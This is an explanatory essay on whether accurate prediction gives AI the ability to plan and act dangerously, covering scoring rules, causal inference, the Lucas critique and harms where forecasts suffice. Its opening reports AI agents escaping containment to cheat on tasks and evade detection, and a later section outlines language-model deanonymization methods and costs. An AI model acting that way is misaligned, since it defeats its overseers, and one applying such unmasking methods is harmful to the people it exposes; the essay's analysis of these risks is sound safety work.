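# Does Excellent Prediction Confer the Ability to Plan and Act Dangerously?

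## Predicting, intervening and planning: the basic distinctions

In artificial intelligence, a *predictor* is a system that outputs probabilities for facts or events it has not seen. Its developers train or score it on the accuracy of those probabilities. AI weather models, for example, take in the state of the atmosphere and return the chance of rain or heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that they forecast record-breaking heat more accurately than older physics-based simulations. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs programs until a test passes. Some researchers propose building very strong AI that only predicts, in the hope that it will be safer than AI that acts.

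Misconduct by AI agents is part of the reason to seek an alternative to them. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an alternative, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The alternative, called Scientist AI, rests on the distinction between predicting what agents do and being an agent, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues draw in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

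Whether the hope is sound depends on how separate prediction and action are. A system can forecast very well without knowing what would happen if somebody acted differently, and even a system that knows this can pursue no goals. But much of what an agent needs is knowledge, which a strong predictor has plenty of, and the missing parts may be easy to add.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Calibration alone is easy to get. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. These forecasts lack sharpness, which is how far a forecast narrows down the outcome. Forecasters therefore aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated, as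 *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

A *proper scoring rule* rewards both qualities with one number. It computes a penalty from the stated probability and the outcome, and a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it really holds. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster thinks rain has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30. The logarithmic score, −log p(y), gives a larger penalty the less probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. Developers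 use it to train language models to predict the next word of a text.

### Seeing and doing

The *observational distribution*, written P(Y | X), describes how often Y occurs among cases where X happens to take a given value and nobody has interfered. The *interventional distribution*, written P(Y | do(X)), describes how often Y occurs when somebody sets X from outside. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines this as replacing the process that normally determines X with a fixed value and leaving every other process as it was. If X is a prescription, the doctor's reasons for writing it no longer determine X, but the drug still affects the body in the same way.

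P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) can differ a great deal. In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) remark that an earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death among patients with heart failure, but nobody would propose to save lives by ending hospital admissions. The two distributions usually differ because of *confounding*, in which a hidden common cause makes two things go together although one may not affect the other in that way. In the paper's main example, women who smoke while pregnant also differ from those who do not in diet, drinking and access to prenatal care, all of which affect whether the infant survives. As Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, a model of how the variables occur together can be used to answer only questions about P(Y | X), whereas a causal model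 can also be used to answer questions about P(Y | do(X)).

### One thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, 500 of them severely and 500 mildly. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
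| Severe, untreated | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |

A perfect forecaster who learns only whether a patient had the treatment would give treated patients a 50% chance of recovery, because 160 + 90 = 250 of the 500 treated patients recovered. It would give untreated patients a 68% chance, because 20 + 320 = 340 of the 500 untreated patients recovered. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but anyone who read them as advice would conclude that the treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 18 percentage points.

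If the doctors treated everyone, 0.4 × 500 + 0.9 × 500 = 650 patients would recover, or 65%. If they treated no one, 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 500 = 500 would, or 50%. So the treatment is worth 15 points, and the forecast points the wrong way. (Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox.) Writing the two quantities one above the other shows where the error comes from:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%

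P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

Both lines use the same recovery rates and differ only in their weights. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients, because doctors sought them out, but 50% of the whole population.

Better scoring does not fix this. The forecaster who says 50% and 68% has an average Brier score of 0.234. A rival who announced 65% and 50%, the correct answers to the question about treatment, would score 0.261, which is worse. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the average penalty is lowest exactly when the forecast equals the distribution of Y given the information X. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the system towards the observational numbers and penalises it for reporting the interventional ones where the two differ. A larger dataset or a more flexible algorithm does not close the gap either,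 as van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) point out for cancer prognosis in *From algorithms to action*.

Telling the forecaster the severity does fix the problem. Its forecasts then match the four rates in the table. The treated do better in both groups, by 20 points among the severe and 10 among the mild, and averaging over the population, which is half severe and half mild, gives the correct rates of 65% with treatment and 50% without. The Brier score also falls, to 0.185, so training for accuracy rewards using severity wherever somebody has recorded it, and in this case that also helps the forecaster learn the effects of actions.

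The repair works only because severity is the only thing that shaped both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery. If the doctors had also considered how frail a patient looked, and never recorded it, some error would remain. The doctors must also have sometimes given different treatments to equally sick patients, so that the results can be compared. In a clinic that Park and Lee describe, every older patient gets one treatment and every younger patient the other, so even complete records of age would not show how the older patients would fare on the alternative. (A theorem discussed later addresses how far observational data can go in general.) Extra inputs do not always help, either. Hernán and colleagues point out that among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked die less often, so a program that automatically adjusts for birth weight may conclude that smoking protects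 them. Birth weight should not be held fixed in this case, because smoking itself lowers it.

Real prognostic models often leave out treatment. In the example, a forecaster who learned only the severity would give 36% to severe patients and 82% to mild ones, and would again be perfectly calibrated. A clinician who saw the 36% might decide that severe patients are too ill to benefit and withhold the treatment from the group that gains most from it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe the same mistake in advanced lung cancer. An accurate model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so a clinician may spare them radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it. The forecast doesn't show how withholding radiotherapy would change survival, because it is based on doctors continuing to treat patients as they always have.

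A case in *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that assumption. A model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If it was trained on patients who had minimal treatment, a heavy treatment may extend the patient's life. If it was trained on patients who had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care is the kinder choice. The same prediction can therefore support opposite actions, and the clinician cannot tell from the prediction alone which patients the model was trained on.

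### World models, policies, planners and agents

The four rates in the table make up a very small *world model*, a model of what follows each possible action in each situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied both to passive models, which learn from recordings how scenes tend to unfold, and to action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions. Only action-conditioned models fit the definition used here. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, formally define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability P(s′ | a, s) that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the clinic, the states are severe and mild, the actions are to treat or not, and the next state is recovery or its absence.

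A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The rule can involve chance. The doctors' policy, for example, is to treat a severe patient with probability 80% and a mild one with probability 20%. The misleading forecasts of 50% and 68% were true under that policy but would stop being true if it changed.

A *planner* is a system that, given a goal, finds a sequence of actions likely to reach it. Suppose the clinic has 500 doses, the number its doctors use now, and wants as many recoveries as possible. Current practice yields 590 recoveries. Giving every dose to a mild patient would yield 550, and giving every dose to a severe patient would yield 600, so a planner using the table would choose to treat severe patients. A planner given the goal of as few recoveries as possible would use the same table and choose to treat nobody. The goal is not part of the world model, which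 works equally well for either one.

Search is trivial in this example, but it is usually hard. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code and determine exactly what position follows each move. Hernán and colleagues observe that in such a setting the distinction between prediction and causal inference stops mattering for decisions, since an algorithm that knows the rules can work out the result of any move. Yet no computer can play perfectly, because there are far too many possible continuations to check. Complete knowledge of consequences therefore does not by itself produce good actions. Zhu describes model predictive control, a method engineers often use to control machines, in which they plan only a limited number of steps ahead, carry out the first action, observe the result and plan again.

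A planner that prints its plan and stops is not yet an agent, since nothing carries the plan out. Where agency begins is disputed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven rival accounts before defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe fails this test because it would stay where it is if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because it would keep switching the heater as before if the heater were rewired to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room. By the same reasoning, the paper concludes that a trained AI policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. On this account, deciding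 whether a predictor is an agent requires examining how it was produced as well as the finished system.

### What dangerous action requires

An AI system needs three things to do serious harm through its own actions. It needs *knowledge of what actions lead to*, which the forecaster who saw only treatment lacked and the four-row table provides. It needs *a way of finding good actions*, which was a matter of comparing three allocations in the clinic and is out of reach for perfect play in Go. And it needs *a goal together with the means to act on it*: something to aim for, and the doses and authority to carry the decision out. (People can also do harm with a forecast alone, in which case they supply whatever the forecast lacks.)

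*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, contains the closest published parallel. It names three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It claims that dangerous agency requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. This scheme separates goals from means but groups knowledge and reasoning together under intelligence. Separating knowledge from search is more useful for judging predictors, because the two can come from different places. A predictor may hold the knowledge while a few lines of ordinary code do the searching and a user types in the goal. The paper acknowledges that a language model with no goals of its own can serve goals that somebody writes into its input.

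A predictor may well lack one of the three requirements, but this is a weaker argument for safety than it first looks, because safety depends on how easily somebody, or a later stage of training, can add what is missing. Each later section therefore covers which of the three requirements a predictor supplies and what it takes to add the rest.

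## Why economists do not judge a policy model by its forecasts

By the early 1970s economists had built large statistical models of national economies that successfully forecast output, prices and unemployment a few quarters ahead. They also used the models to predict the effects of policies, such as what would happen to unemployment if a government let prices rise faster permanently. Economists have found several reasons why a model's success at forecasting does not justify trusting it on policy. These reasons show that a system can predict much about the future correctly and still be wrong about the effects of actions.

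### Policies that change how people behave

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), started from the framework that most policy advisers used. It describes the economy by an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ stands for policies such as tax rates, εₜ is a random shock, and θ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, an economist keeps θ, feeds in a different path for x and reads off what happens to y. If θ really is fixed, a model with small forecast errors also gives reliable answers about policy.

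Lucas objected that θ is not fixed. It summarises how households spend and how firms invest and set prices. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on the policy in force. When a government makes a lasting change to its policy, people change their decision rules, and so θ changes. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule.

His best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. Lucas imagined many separate markets in which suppliers see the price of their own good at once but have to guess the general price level. A baker who sees the price of bread rise cannot tell whether people want more bread, in which case baking more pays, or whether all prices are rising, in which case it doesn't. The baker guesses that it is a bit of both and bakes somewhat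 more. Added up over all markets, this gives

output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that b is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist who ignores expectations will find that output exceeds its normal level by 0.5 × inflation − 1, in per cent, and this formula will forecast well as long as average inflation stays at 2%. But it would mislead a government that used it to set policy. It predicts that holding inflation at 6% would keep output 2% above normal for ever, when in fact suppliers would come to expect 6%, they would no longer be surprised, and output would return to normal. The formula would then be 0.5 × inflation − 3. Even b can change, because suppliers who have lived through erratic inflation will attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond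 less.

Lucas's example poses a different problem from the clinic with 1,000 patients. In the clinic, severity distorted the comparison between treated and untreated patients, but treating more people did not change how the drug worked. In Lucas's example, nothing distorts the comparison, and surprise inflation does raise output. But P(Y | do(X)) is calculated as if every process other than the one setting X stays the same, and a lasting change of policy also changes what people expect. To get the right answer, an economist has to model the intervention as a change to the government's rule, not just to this year's inflation.

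The resulting errors can be large and can go in either direction. Two economists, Hall and Jorgenson, had estimated how much a tax credit for new equipment would raise investment by American firms, treating each change in the credit as permanent. But governments that use such a credit to fight a slump intend it to be temporary, and a firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy equipment before it does. Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, with gaps of five years, would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implied, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower this figure somewhat.

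Lucas explained how the models could forecast well while θ kept moving by pointing to what forecasters did in practice. They ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and lowered an equation's intercept when its recent forecasts had been too high. These habits let them keep up with a drifting θ over a few quarters, but didn't show where θ would go under an untried policy. He therefore called the features that make for good short-term forecasts "unrelated" to the evaluation of policy. He thought economists could still foresee a policy's effects where a government follows a stable rule that people understand, because they can estimate from past data how behaviour varies with the rule. He thought no model, then or later, could forecast the effects of arbitrary decisions that the government doesn't announce.

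### Poor forecasts from a sound policy model

A model can also forecast badly and still be right about what policies do. Economists who model a country's taxes and benefits may know quite accurately how much revenue a higher tax rate would raise, but their forecast of next year's revenue can still be far off because consumer spending or inflation jumps for unrelated reasons. Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, use this example to argue that forecast failure alone is no reason to throw out a policy model.

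They also describe a British case. The Banking Act of 1984 let banks pay interest on checking accounts, and over a couple of years people increased their holdings of cash and checking deposits by more than 40%. Economists had explained these holdings by the interest people gave up by not putting the money elsewhere, and their equations failed badly after 1985. The equations held steady once economists subtracted the interest that checking accounts now paid. People were responding to the cost of holding money as they always had, but economists had measured that cost wrongly. A crude forecasting rule, which assumes that money will grow as fast in the next period as it did in the last, did not break down at all.

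The crude rule contains no tax or interest rate, so it implies that no policy has any effect. Hendry and Mizon imagine a finance minister who is alarmed by the best available forecast and introduces a major new policy. If the forecast came from the crude rule, the statistician has no grounds for revising it, yet nobody would believe that the policy will change nothing. Hendry and Mizon propose keeping the crude forecast and adding the change that the policy model predicts. In their algebra, each model alone is wrong on average, but the sum is right on average if the earlier upheaval did not change how people respond to policy.

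Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, extends the argument and uses it against Lucas. In Hendry's view, big forecast failures come mainly from sudden shifts in averages, such as the jump in money holdings, rather than from people revising their decision rules. People who live through such shifts would do well to form expectations using crude rules that adapt quickly. They would not need to change those rules when policy changed, so θ could stay the same. According to Hendry, evidence was also accumulating that the effect Lucas described is absent in practice.

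One of Hendry's own simulations makes that evidence less reassuring. He simulated an economy with two variables for 120 periods and, halfway through, reversed the signs of three of the four coefficients that determine how each variable responds to past values of both. Standard tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time, and a model fitted to the whole period sometimes gave the wrong sign for a policy's effects. Economists could therefore miss the kind of change Lucas feared, and Hendry concedes that this may be why they have seldom found one. Lucas and Hendry disagree about how people form expectations and why forecasts fail, but both reject forecast accuracy as a way to choose a policy model.

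### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need a forecast and nothing more. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate them from the rest with a line of calculus. Let Y be an outcome such as rain, X₀ a decision, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, a function that the decision-maker already knows. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (evaluated at Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

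The first term is the decision's value for a given outcome, and calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the value the decision has because it changes the outcome, which depends on ∂Y/∂X₀, the causal effect of the decision on Y.

Taking an umbrella does not affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the prediction term remains. If getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, a person should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A rain dance helps a farmer only if it brings rain, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the decision depends on whether dancing causes rain, which the farmer could not learn from even a perfect rain forecast.

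For umbrella problems, a model's numbers need not describe real causes as long as its forecasts are accurate. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli explained why the model that forecasts best may not be the true one. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of unavoidable noise, the square of the model's bias, and the variance that comes from estimating the model on limited data. The true causal model has no bias, but if it has many parts that are hard to estimate, its variance can be so high that a simpler, false model forecasts better.

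The model that forecasts best can omit a variable that matters for choosing actions, as an extension of an example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows. Suppose the data put a variable's effect at 4, give or take 10, and the true effect is 4. When the variable equals 1, leaving it out of the model adds a squared error of 4² = 16 to the forecast, while including it adds 10² = 100 on average. Leaving it out gives better forecasts, but anyone who used the resulting model to choose actions would overlook something that works. More data reduces this problem by making the estimates more precise. It does not reduce confounding or the shifts that Lucas described in the same way, so those matter more for AI systems trained on enormous datasets.

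Kleinberg and colleagues tested their idea on hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. About 500,000 beneficiaries a year have one of these operations, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the decision to operate depends on a forecast of whether the patient will live long enough to enjoy the result.

The researchers started with a sample of 7.4 million beneficiaries and selected the 98,090 who had a replacement in 2010. Of these, 1.4% died within a month of surgery and another 4.2% died in the following eleven months. The researchers counted an operation as futile if the patient died in those eleven months. They did not count deaths in the first month, since the operation itself may have caused them. They then fitted a regression to 65,395 of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims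 and a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. They tested it on the other 32,695.

| Patients with the highest predicted risk | Died 1–12 months after surgery | Futile operations averted per year | Spending redirected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | $30 million |
| Top 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | $121 million |
| Top 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | $158 million |
| Top 20% | 15.2% | 12,317 | $185 million |

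The last two columns come from a simulation of all of Medicare, in which the researchers gave the riskiest patients' operations to people who met Medicare's guidelines but had not had surgery, starting with those at the median predicted risk. Passing over the riskiest 10% would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, between three and four for every futile operation avoided.

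The example is close to an umbrella problem, but only because the researchers could settle the causal questions in advance. They took it as known that a new joint helps a patient who survives. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might have the most to gain, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary much with predicted risk. The simulation is weaker because the model was trained only on patients whom surgeons had chosen to operate on, and the researchers then used it to assign risks to patients who had not had the operation. If surgeons had turned some of those patients away for frailty that never appeared in a claim, the model would underestimate their risk.

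### Accurate warnings with uncertain benefits

Since 2012 Wisconsin has run a system that predicts how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about the pupil and the school, and sorts pupils into low, moderate and high risk. The state advises schools to help the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils to see whether the predictions were accurate and whether they did any good.

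The system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. Given one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, it rated the first as lower risk about 80% of the time. It consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating on time, but schools mostly need the ranking.

The system assigns risk labels by a cutoff, so the researchers estimated the effect of a high-risk label by comparing pupils just on either side of it. These pupils are nearly alike, except that those on one side get the label and the priority that goes with it, so any jump in the graduation rate at the cutoff is an estimate of the label's effect. Being labeled high risk instead of moderate risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label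 may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 1,888 pupils near the cutoff, and it does not show how the label affected pupils at much higher risk.

Earlier evidence is also limited. In a US Department of Education trial across 73 schools in three Midwestern states, warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no visible effect on the other outcomes measured. By contrast, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. That programme combined data with advising, so the trial does not show what warnings achieve alone.

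Perdomo and colleagues suspect that Wisconsin's schools may have lacked the guidance and money to act on the warnings. They also question whether schools need individual scores. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and facts about schools and districts alone identify a group of pupils who are about as suitable for help, if the help works equally well for anyone not already very likely to graduate. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news outlet, that predicting at this level offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". (A later section describes AI critics that predict an agent's failures accurately but do not prevent them.)

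A risk score also leaves out why a pupil is at risk. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model to show how much this can matter. A college student returns for a second year only if they are not overworked at a job and have grasped the calculus that later courses require. The college can offer each student either financial aid, which fixes the overwork, or tutoring, which fixes the calculus. Suppose that each problem independently affects a quarter of students. Out of 16 students, 9 then have neither problem, 3 are only overworked, 3 only lack calculus, and 1 has both problems. Suppose also that a returning student is worth 1 to the college, and that aid or tutoring costs 0.5.

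| What the college finds out about each student | Wrong forecasts of who returns | Best policy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will return | 0 of 16 | Do nothing | 0 |
| Whether the student is overworked | 3 of 16 | Aid for the 4 who are | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Whether calculus is the student's only problem | 4 of 16 | Tutoring for the 3 for whom it is | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |

A perfect forecast picks out the 7 students who will leave, but tutoring all of them would cost 3.5 and keep only 3. The college does better knowing either of the facts that predict leaving less accurately. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove a general version of this result for yes-or-no variables, showing that predicting the outcome is never the most useful measurement unless a single action is decisive for improving that outcome. The college in their model already knows exactly what aid and tutoring do, so knowing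 the effects of each action does not close the gap between forecasting well and choosing well. But the theorem only covers forecasts of one outcome. A general predictor could also estimate whether a student is overworked, and a college that asked for that estimate would get most of what it needs.

### How common are umbrella problems?

Kleinberg and colleagues called prediction problems common and important. Their examples include judges deciding whom to hold in jail before trial, cities choosing which restaurants to inspect, and workers working out how much to save in case they lose their jobs. But Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that pure prediction problems are rare when institutions make decisions about people, because the decision usually affects the outcome they are predicting.

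All four co-wrote the 35-author 2025 paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues, which takes a more conditional view. In their view, a forecast is enough if the decision-maker can work out how each possible decision would have turned out in any past case. This is easy for the umbrella, since the rain would have fallen anyway, but impossible for a drug, since nobody sees how a treated patient would have fared without it.

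Their example of a case where prediction may be enough is a Los Angeles programme that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them a large cash payment. If the money prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who would otherwise lose their home, the programme only needs to find those people. If the money helps only some of them, predicting who needs it is not enough.

A forecast of how long someone will be unemployed can be enough for one decision and not for another. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using such a forecast to help people plan their savings. It suits that decision because saving more does little to change how long a person is unemployed. An American programme used much the same forecast to decide who had to attend job training and other services. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that in a study of the programme, predicted time on benefits was in general unrelated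 to how much the services helped, so the forecast could not show who would gain from them.

Courts face a similar contrast. Holding defendants in jail largely prevents them from committing new crimes outside before trial, so a judge who knows the risk also knows roughly what detention would prevent. The effects of supervised release, which can mean anything from an electronic tag to help from a counsellor, are much less certain. Cook County, which includes Chicago, for a time recommended it based on the same kind of risk score. Liu, Raji and colleagues analysed the county's data and found that supervision appeared to reduce missed court dates slightly more for riskier defendants, but the size of the effect differed considerably between racial groups. Choosing people by risk therefore did not reliably select those whom supervision helped most. The researchers caution that the data are too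 limited to settle what the county should do.

A risk score doesn't estimate an intervention's effects, but an institution may still have good reasons to use one. It may want to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more, and it is much easier to estimate who is in trouble than what an intervention does for each person.

A system that only forecasts can supply all the missing information for a decision, provided somebody already knows what the action does. This is as true of harmful decisions as of helpful ones. Nobody in this dispute has counted how many decisions meet that condition. A count by subject would mean little, because jail and supervised release use the same forecast, yet only one of them meets the condition.

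## Harms for which a forecast is enough

A stalker whose target has moved away has a goal, a plan and the means to carry it out, and lacks only the new address. Visiting a house does not change who lives there, so the causal term that Kleinberg and colleagues identified is zero, and finding the address is a prediction problem, like deciding whether to take an umbrella. The same is true for a burglar who wants to know when a family will be away, a hacker looking for a company with an unpatched server, or a fund manager who wants to sell shares to others before the price falls. The predictor needs no goal or plan of its own, and no way to act beyond displaying an answer.

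A forecast may be enough for harmful decisions more often than for helpful ones. A school choosing whom to tutor needs to know who would benefit, which varies from pupil to pupil. The effects of publishing someone's home address, jailing them or shooting them are much easier to foresee. Blackmail is one exception, because the blackmailer also has to judge how the victim will respond to a threat.

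### The names behind anonymous accounts

Pseudonyms protect people online mainly because unmasking someone takes hours of work. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer facts such as a person's location, job and income from ordinary posts. *SPARC* (2026) describes that study's test data as 520 real Reddit profiles with eight attributes. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) later tested a group of cooperating agents on Reddit users. Measured against human judgement, the agents' inferences were correct 85% of the time at their lowest level of stated confidence and 100% of the time at the two highest.

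Naming a person is harder than inferring their attributes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and usernames from each profile and gave the rest to a language-model agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person for 226 users (67%) and the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were not hiding, and the researchers acknowledge that their profiles are much easier to identify than most. They also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published. It appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, though the researchers had to judge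 the matches by hand.

An agent that searches the web does more than predict, but the same paper also reports a method that uses no agent. Ordinary code calls language models to summarise each profile, shortlists the most similar profiles, and then calls a model to pick the most likely match and state its confidence. The researchers used this method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found the right account for 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

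A system that only answers questions can identify some people from text that doesn't name them. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 combinations of model and settings on 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people, with the names removed. The best five combinations, all with web search, identified 47–48% of the people. Without search, three models that anyone can download identified 15–28%, using only what they had learned in training. The study doesn't show how many people are at risk, because its subjects had all publicised themselves on Reddit.

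Calibration makes these guesses more dangerous. Six of the combinations with search got only 18–45% of their proposed names right overall, but 89–97% of those they marked as high or very high confidence. A malicious user who wants a few reliable names can discard the rest, so the accurate statements of uncertainty that developers want from a predictor help that user too. Not every model states its uncertainty accurately. When Wen and Li took search away from DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the share of its most confident answers that were correct fell from 99% to 55%.

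Lermen and colleagues stress that their models use the same clues as a skilled investigator. But the models are cheaper, and at $4 a profile, a government could try to unmask 1,000 critics for $4,000.

### Choosing whom to stop or bomb

Police forces and armies already have the staff, weapons and authority to act once they are given a name. In the United States, the Border Patrol uses AI to scan licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags the cars for officers to pull over. The Associated Press revealed the programme in 2025 (Laperruque, 2026, *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*).

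A much deadlier but disputed case is Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza, according to an April 2024 report by the sister publications +972 and Local Call. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) notes that the report relies on unnamed intelligence officers and that Fortune could not verify it. The officers said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Its list reportedly held up to 37,000 potential targets at one point, and officers reportedly spent seconds on each, mostly confirming that the target was a man.

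In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Emelie Andersin describes Where's Daddy, a companion system to Lavender. It reportedly tracked people whom Lavender had flagged and alerted the military when they returned home, so that the military could bomb them there. If these reports are right, software identified the targets and where they would be, and people did everything else.

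The officers also said that Lavender was 90% accurate. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reports that this figure came from checking a random sample of Lavender's predictions. If the sample came from the target list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there.

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Under the IDF's rules, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. In its 2024 statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The two sides therefore disagree about both whether Lavender makes forecasts and how carefully officers checked its output.

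An army that is ready to act can do just as much damage when its information is wrong. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) says that at least 175 people died and that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the military's record of the site was out of date. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

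AI's role in the strike remains unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, but better image recognition would not have corrected an outdated record.

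### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate system is usually wrong when it predicts that something rare will happen. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million will commit a serious attack next year, and a system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 future attackers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags are future attackers. If detectives first narrow the search to 1,000 people, including all 100 future attackers, the same system flags 90 of them and 9 others, so about 91% of the people it flags are future attackers.

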